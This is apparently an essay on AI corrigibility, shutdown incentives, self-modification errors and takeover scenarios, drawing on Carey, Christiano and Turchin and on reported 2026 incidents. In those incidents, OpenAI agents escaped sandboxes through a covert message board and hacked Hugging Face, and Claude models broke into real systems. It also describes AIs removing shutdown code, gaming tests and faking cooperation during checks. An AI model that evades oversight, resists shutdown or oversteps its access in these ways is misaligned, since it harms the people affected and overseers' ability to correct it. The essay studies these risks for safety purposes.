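where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, so the AI should listen to the human's advice.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's formula contains a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both of which beat the safe action. It still takes the human's advice as evidence about θ, but no value of θ would change its mind. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, it causes a loss of 50. Even if every other case turned out as well as possible, the average result would be

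0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

An off switch helps if the AI shuts down automatically when ordered to, but not if the AI decides whether to obey, because the faulty AI expects to gain by carrying on. With automatic shutdown, the human can choose the safe action and then order a shutdown, which yields 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the switch, the faulty version will take it.

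Rewarding the AI for shutting down is also unreliable. If the reward is too large, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it would have received by continuing, a trivial gain or loss can decide whether it keeps its shutdown switch. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would bring a slight loss, but removes it if reusing the hardware would bring a slight gain. For a self-improving system, that gain could be as small as the memory freed by deleting the shutdown code.

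Besides making a system indifferent to shutdown, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a proposal to build one that behaves as if shutdown will never happen. A system built this way has no reason to resist shutdown, but when it cleans up its code, it may also see no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The system should have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. Lenat did something similar with Eurisko by moving a small layer of code to where the program couldn't modify it, though Eurisko wasn't trying to regain the ability to change it.

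### Christiano's case that small errors shrink

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he defines the term as an AI's disposition to help people stay informed, remain in control and correct its mistakes. He argues that a system with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still know that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. If the system wants to satisfy the overseer, it will help correct its own error and try to build successors that are more accurate too.

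On this view, self-modification doesn't have to be perfect. Christiano compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slope leads you back to the path, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall.

The disagreement with Omohundro's argument is mainly about the system's goals. Omohundro considered systems with goals of their own, whereas Christiano has in mind a system that acts on its overseer's present preferences. Those include the preference that it accept correction, so letting people change it is part of pursuing its goals.

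Sharing people's long-term values isn't enough to keep a system open to correction. Christiano concedes that if a system accepts correction only because it expects correction to serve those values, a slight difference between its values and its overseer's could make the two adversaries. He agrees with the pessimists that errors in that kind of system can be very dangerous, so he is closer to them than his conclusion suggests.

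A simple model makes the difference between the two views clearer. Let e be the size of the system's error, d the new error that each change adds, and k the fraction of the existing error that the system and its overseers remove between changes. Then

new e = (1 − k)e + d.

If d is 1 and k is 0.2, the error levels off at d/k, or 5 units. If the system protects its errors, k is zero and the error reaches 50 units after 50 changes.

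According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an agent that chooses its actions imperfectly can become exponentially less aligned as it modifies itself, while incomplete knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. An error that grew by 5% with each change would be more than 11 times as large after 50 changes, even if no new errors were added.

### How large an error can it tolerate?

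Christiano considers an error tolerable as long as the system still wants correction and can take part in it, but he gives no number for that limit. Suppose that in the model above, the system stops cooperating once its error exceeds 8 units. Ordinary changes add 1 unit each and leave the error at 5. But if one change adds 5 units, the error jumps to 9, correction stops, and every later error stays.

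A small error can also make a system harder to correct than a large one would. Carey's sign error changed one character and made the AI ignore its overseer, while a system could be badly wrong about what people enjoy and still let them switch it off. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would make it impossible to correct, but he hopes designers can build systems in which such changes are unlikely.

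One reason for this hope is that the necessary knowledge seems easy to learn. A system doesn't need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they want a machine to stop when they press the off button, or that they would object to being misled. Christiano expects more intelligent systems to make fewer mistakes about this. But he acknowledges that a learned disposition could fail in unfamiliar situations and can't be the only protection against such failures.

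Critics concentrate on this weakness. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares repeated correction to developing a cargo ship by testing it on a lake. The builders will soon fix every leak they can see, but however much they test on the lake, they won't know whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers can correct an AI's visible faults and still have no evidence about how it will behave after it has redesigned parts of itself. Training away a particular kind of bad behaviour may also hide its cause rather than remove it.

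A cooperative AI might not help much here, because it has never been in those conditions either. It can report every fault it knows about and still miss the one that matters. Codex was in roughly this position in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. It would repair its programs, usually successfully, but it often didn't detect that they had failed. Its large improvement after it learned what the checks were for gives Christiano's view some support, since a system that sought correction would presumably build good alarms without a special instruction. But it could build them only for the kinds of failure it thought of.

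The cargo-ship argument goes further and concludes that developing AI by repeated correction is almost certain to fail. That conclusion is much too confident, because the evidence for it is mainly the author's attempts to imagine designs that would pass every test and go wrong later. The author admits that this exercise could exaggerate the danger by encouraging people to invent implausible flaws. It could also understate the danger, because it misses any flaws that nobody has imagined.

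Developers can at least check whether a system still accepts correction after each change. They could tell a new version to stop halfway through a task, or announce that they are about to replace its instructions, and see whether it interferes. Such a test would catch an accidental loss of cooperation, as when a system deletes its shutdown code to save memory. It is much less reliable for a system that has already acquired a goal it acts to preserve, because a capable one may recognise the test and cooperate until it ends.

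## The same error early and late

An error that stops a system from working is harmless only if nothing important depends on the system. Early on, that is usually true. Later, people may have handed the system work that they can't easily take back, or the system may have taken that work from them.

### One missing file at three stages

Suppose an AI that manages electricity supply tidies up its own software and deletes a file it needs only at startup. The deletion has no effect until the next restart, when the AI fails to start.

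If the system is still being tested on a simulated grid, its engineers read the error message, restore the file from a backup and lose an afternoon of work.

If it is running the grid for a real region, the harm depends on two lengths of time. Let T be the time people need to restore the supply, either by repairing the system or by running the grid by hand. Let R be the time that hospitals and other essential services can manage on their own reserves. Serious harm then lasts for about

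max(0, T − R).

If the repair takes four hours and the hospitals have fuel for 24, the failure is an expensive nuisance. If nobody can find the fault for four days and the last operators who could run the grid by hand have retired, serious harm lasts for the three days after the fuel runs out. A system that works well tends to make this worse. Its managers see less reason to pay for trained operators and spare fuel, so T rises and R falls even as every performance figure improves.

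At the third stage, the system decides what the power stations, factories and repair crews do, and no human can overrule it. It deletes the same file, but now it also controls the backups and the machines people would need to restore them, so T could be months, or the supply might never come back.

The error disables the system equally at all three stages. In Bostrom's terms, it is a benign failure at the first stage but could be a malignant one at the third, because so much has gone right for the system by then.

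### Why young systems take bigger risks

Turchin expects a self-improving AI's attitude to risk to change as it gains power. He calls the AI young until it has taken over the Earth, and mature afterwards. He also distinguishes evolutionary from revolutionary self-improvement. Evolutionary changes, such as learning new facts, getting more computing power or writing a new subroutine, are small and fairly predictable. Revolutionary changes replace something fundamental, such as the system's architecture or its main method of thinking. They produce most of the gains in ability, but they are unpredictable, and the system has to stop and restart to make them.

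A young system could lose everything by waiting, because its makers may switch it off or a rival may overtake it. Turchin therefore expects young systems to favour revolutionary changes, and he expects many of these systems to fail. A mature system has no serious rivals and much to lose, so he expects it to change slowly.

He also gives a condition under which an AI that wants to take over the world would not improve itself first:

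p₁ > p₂ × p₃.

Here p₁ is the system's chance of success as it is, p₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that the self-improvement doesn't destroy it. Suppose a young system has p₁ = 5%, p₂ = 60% and p₃ = 30%. Improving itself first gives it an 18% chance of success (60% × 30%), so it goes ahead, even though it will probably destroy itself. Similar reasoning makes a mature system cautious. If it already has a 99% chance of staying in power, even a change that would guarantee its position is worth making only if it is more than 99% safe.

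This gives some support to the view that careless self-improvers ruin themselves, but it doesn't follow that the survivors were careful. Suppose 100 reckless systems and 10 careful ones each make three revolutionary changes. A reckless system has a 50% chance of surviving each change, and a careful one has a 90% chance. On average, about 12 reckless systems and 7 careful ones survive, so most survivors are reckless systems that got lucky. They may behave cautiously from then on, but they will still have any silent errors they picked up earlier.

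A young system could face severe time pressure. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, assume that about 100 teams are trying to build an AI with general human-level ability and that all will succeed within two years of each other. If the successes are evenly spaced, one team succeeds roughly every seven days. A system that took two weeks to test a change could lose its lead. These figures are guesses, but they show how competition could make testing seem too slow.

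Time pressure can also delay a revolutionary change. Turchin points out that such a change takes time to prepare, so a system in a great hurry may put it off. A system confined by its makers may also be unable to access its own code or obtain better hardware.

He assumes the AI has ambitions of its own. Companies currently decide how fast their systems change, though competition can create the same hurry.

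### Halting or conflict

According to Turchin, a system that changes its own code has to choose between two risks. If it edits the code while that code is running, it may alter the part it is executing and crash. If it edits a copy instead, it must either shut down and restart from the copy or run both versions at once. Running both creates a second system of similar power, and the two may conflict.

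Turchin calls the old version the parent and the new one the child. The parent should test whether the child is more capable, has bugs and shares the parent's values, and should be able to switch it off before it can resist. The more capable the child is, the easier it is to recognise as an improvement and the harder it is to control. The child may refuse to be switched off, and the parent may refuse to switch itself off when the child is ready to take over. The parent in effect faces the problem that people face with AI, and a mistake in its solution passes to the next generation.

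Today's self-improving agents mostly avoid this choice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a crash eliminates only one candidate, and the old version is a stored file that can't act to prevent its replacement. This protection depends on the agents being unable to change the software that chooses between versions.

The balance between the two risks changes as a system gains power. A crash during a test does little harm. Once the system runs a country's hospitals, even a planned restart is dangerous, because for a while nothing is in charge of them. The system then has good reason to keep the old version running while it tries out the new one, which protects people from a breakdown but makes a conflict between the two versions possible.

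Evolutionary changes, such as learning a new fact or adding a subroutine, reduce both risks because the system doesn't have to rewrite its core or create a rival. This gives a mature system another reason to prefer such changes.

### Breaking down after gaining power

Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible AI catastrophes by how powerful the system is and by who or what causes them. They list several dozen, including these:

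| Stage | What the system is like | Examples of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Skilled at particular tasks, but doesn't improve itself | An accident in critical infrastructure, or a wrong command to an army of robots |
| Young AI | Somewhat more capable than people, and improving itself | The system causes a disaster in order to escape its makers or prevent rival AIs |
| Mature AI | In control of the Earth | The system pursues a harmful goal, fights another AI, or stops working |

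In their chart, the column for an AI's own errors and bugs is empty for young AI and lists breakdowns for mature AI. The entries are only examples, but the pattern makes sense because a young system that breaks down usually does little damage to anything else.

A ruling AI system could break down for many reasons. The radioactive decay of a single atom might flip a bit in the description of its goal. The system might add bugs each time it rewrote its code, or contain "sleeping" bugs from its first programmers that appear only at a very late stage. Parts of it might start competing with each other. It might conclude that its goals were arbitrary and stop. Some of these possibilities are much more speculative than others.

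Wireheading is another possible cause. Turchin writes that an agent will probably halt after hacking its own reward, and that the crash will be catastrophic if the agent already governs the Earth.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider a late breakdown unlikely. They expect the danger from AI to peak after the first self-improving system appears and before one or more AIs gain global power, then decline. They hope that a superhuman AI would find ways, such as a "safe mode", to recover from most bugs. A less centralised design might also survive bugs better, though they think it would be more prone to wars between its parts.

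However, a system that stays in power has a long time to fail. If its chance of a fatal breakdown is only 1% per decade, the chance over 500 years is about 40%. The number of possible internal states also grows so fast with a system's complexity that testing eventually becomes impractical.

### Would its collapse free people?

If a ruling AI stopped working, people would no longer have to obey it, but they would also lose whatever it had been doing for them. Turchin and Denkenberger emphasise the loss. Power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers but are becoming completely dependent on them. Nuclear plants and dams become dangerous without constant maintenance. If a ruling AI halts, everything it controls may stop at once, including its defences against other AIs.

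A partial shutdown could be worse than a total one, which would leave people with only the shortages to deal with. If some of the AI's machines kept running, military drones without central supervision might start a war, for instance.

The outcome probably depends most on how long the system has been in power. A week after it takes over, the power stations still have their old staff, and farmers still know how to farm without it. If an error makes it collapse then, people would be free and could recover quickly. After fifty years, there may be nobody alive who has run a power station, and the machines may have no controls that a person could use, so the same error could kill most people. In terms of the earlier formula, T grows for as long as the system rules.

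The effect of a collapse also depends on the system's aims. If the system was looking after people fairly well, its collapse is a disaster, but if it was about to kill everyone, a collapse that killed half of humanity would still save the other half. A late disabling error can therefore be better than no error, though this is far from what the comforting view promises.

### How a repair hid a warning

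If errors do little harm early and serious harm late, it would help to have them early and learn from them. How well this works depends on what developers do when an error occurs. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented example, and it supports both sides. It shows how a company reacts to warnings, although the fault didn't come from a change the models had made to themselves.

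According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been training and testing AI agents in sandboxes. Many of these agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. In May, some began using an internal software server as a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alarm to agents using the message board and decided the test didn't need to stop.

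On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage, and the security team finally responded. It closed a known loophole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. The rebuild accidentally erased the message board, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to their test.

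The team fixed the visible fault, a broken server, but didn't change the agents' tendency to get around restrictions. The outage was disruptive enough that the team had to fix it, and once they did, everything looked normal again. Something similar happens when performance tests remove only the errors that lower a score.

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an anonymous OpenAI employee described a similar pattern. Models had escaped from sandboxes before, and the company had tried to patch each route, but nobody can patch everything a creative AI might try.

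Repairs of this kind can also increase the eventual damage. Suppose a company gives a system more control after each year without an outage. If engineers fix every fault that causes outages but miss the others, the system gains control faster and still has the faults that become dangerous with more control.

### When a warning worked

OpenAI reacted very differently once it knew about the break-in. It called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

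The investigation also looked for causes that the July repair had not addressed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI also found, Axios reports, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unauthorised methods. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. This training addresses a cause of the behaviour and could prevent very different failures.

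The warning may also have reached other companies. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that the company had reviewed its test records and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. It urged other companies to do similar reviews. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models.

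We can't attribute all of OpenAI's caution to the incident, though. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that wasn't involved in the incident, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its existing policy required a pause at that level. That policy may therefore have contributed as much to OpenAI's caution as the incident did.

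### Warnings that people miss or explain away

Anthropic's review shows that a company can easily misread a failure even when it is looking for one. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

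The first search, which covered about 141,000 records, also missed an incident from January that Anthropic found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The January failure happened early, but it couldn't serve as a warning for seven months because nobody knew about it.

Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it found, but says other gaps probably remain. In a simulation of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, and it is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.

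People may disagree about what a failure means even when everyone knows about it. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the incident as a warning to stop making models smarter. Other experts considered it a normal part of trial and error and no cause for panic. Some sceptics added that the result wasn't very surprising, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, and that frightening stories about its models help the company attract investors. These points are reasonable for one incident, but people could say something similar about almost any early failure, because early failures nearly always happen in tests, under artificial conditions and with little damage.

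People may well ignore the warning in an early failure if it does little damage. Booth notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The lack of damage made it possible to learn from the incident, but also made the incident easier to dismiss. People may also never hear of such failures. According to Booth, California and New York require large AI companies to report a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily, but another company could keep such a failure to itself, and its competitors would learn nothing from it.

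Disabling errors give particularly poor warnings. When a system crashes in a test, engineers learn that it can crash, but not what would happen to people who later depend on it. They can find out by switching off a working system when help is available and seeing how long people can manage without it. If a hospital can't get through a planned six-hour shutdown, it shouldn't give the system more work until it can.
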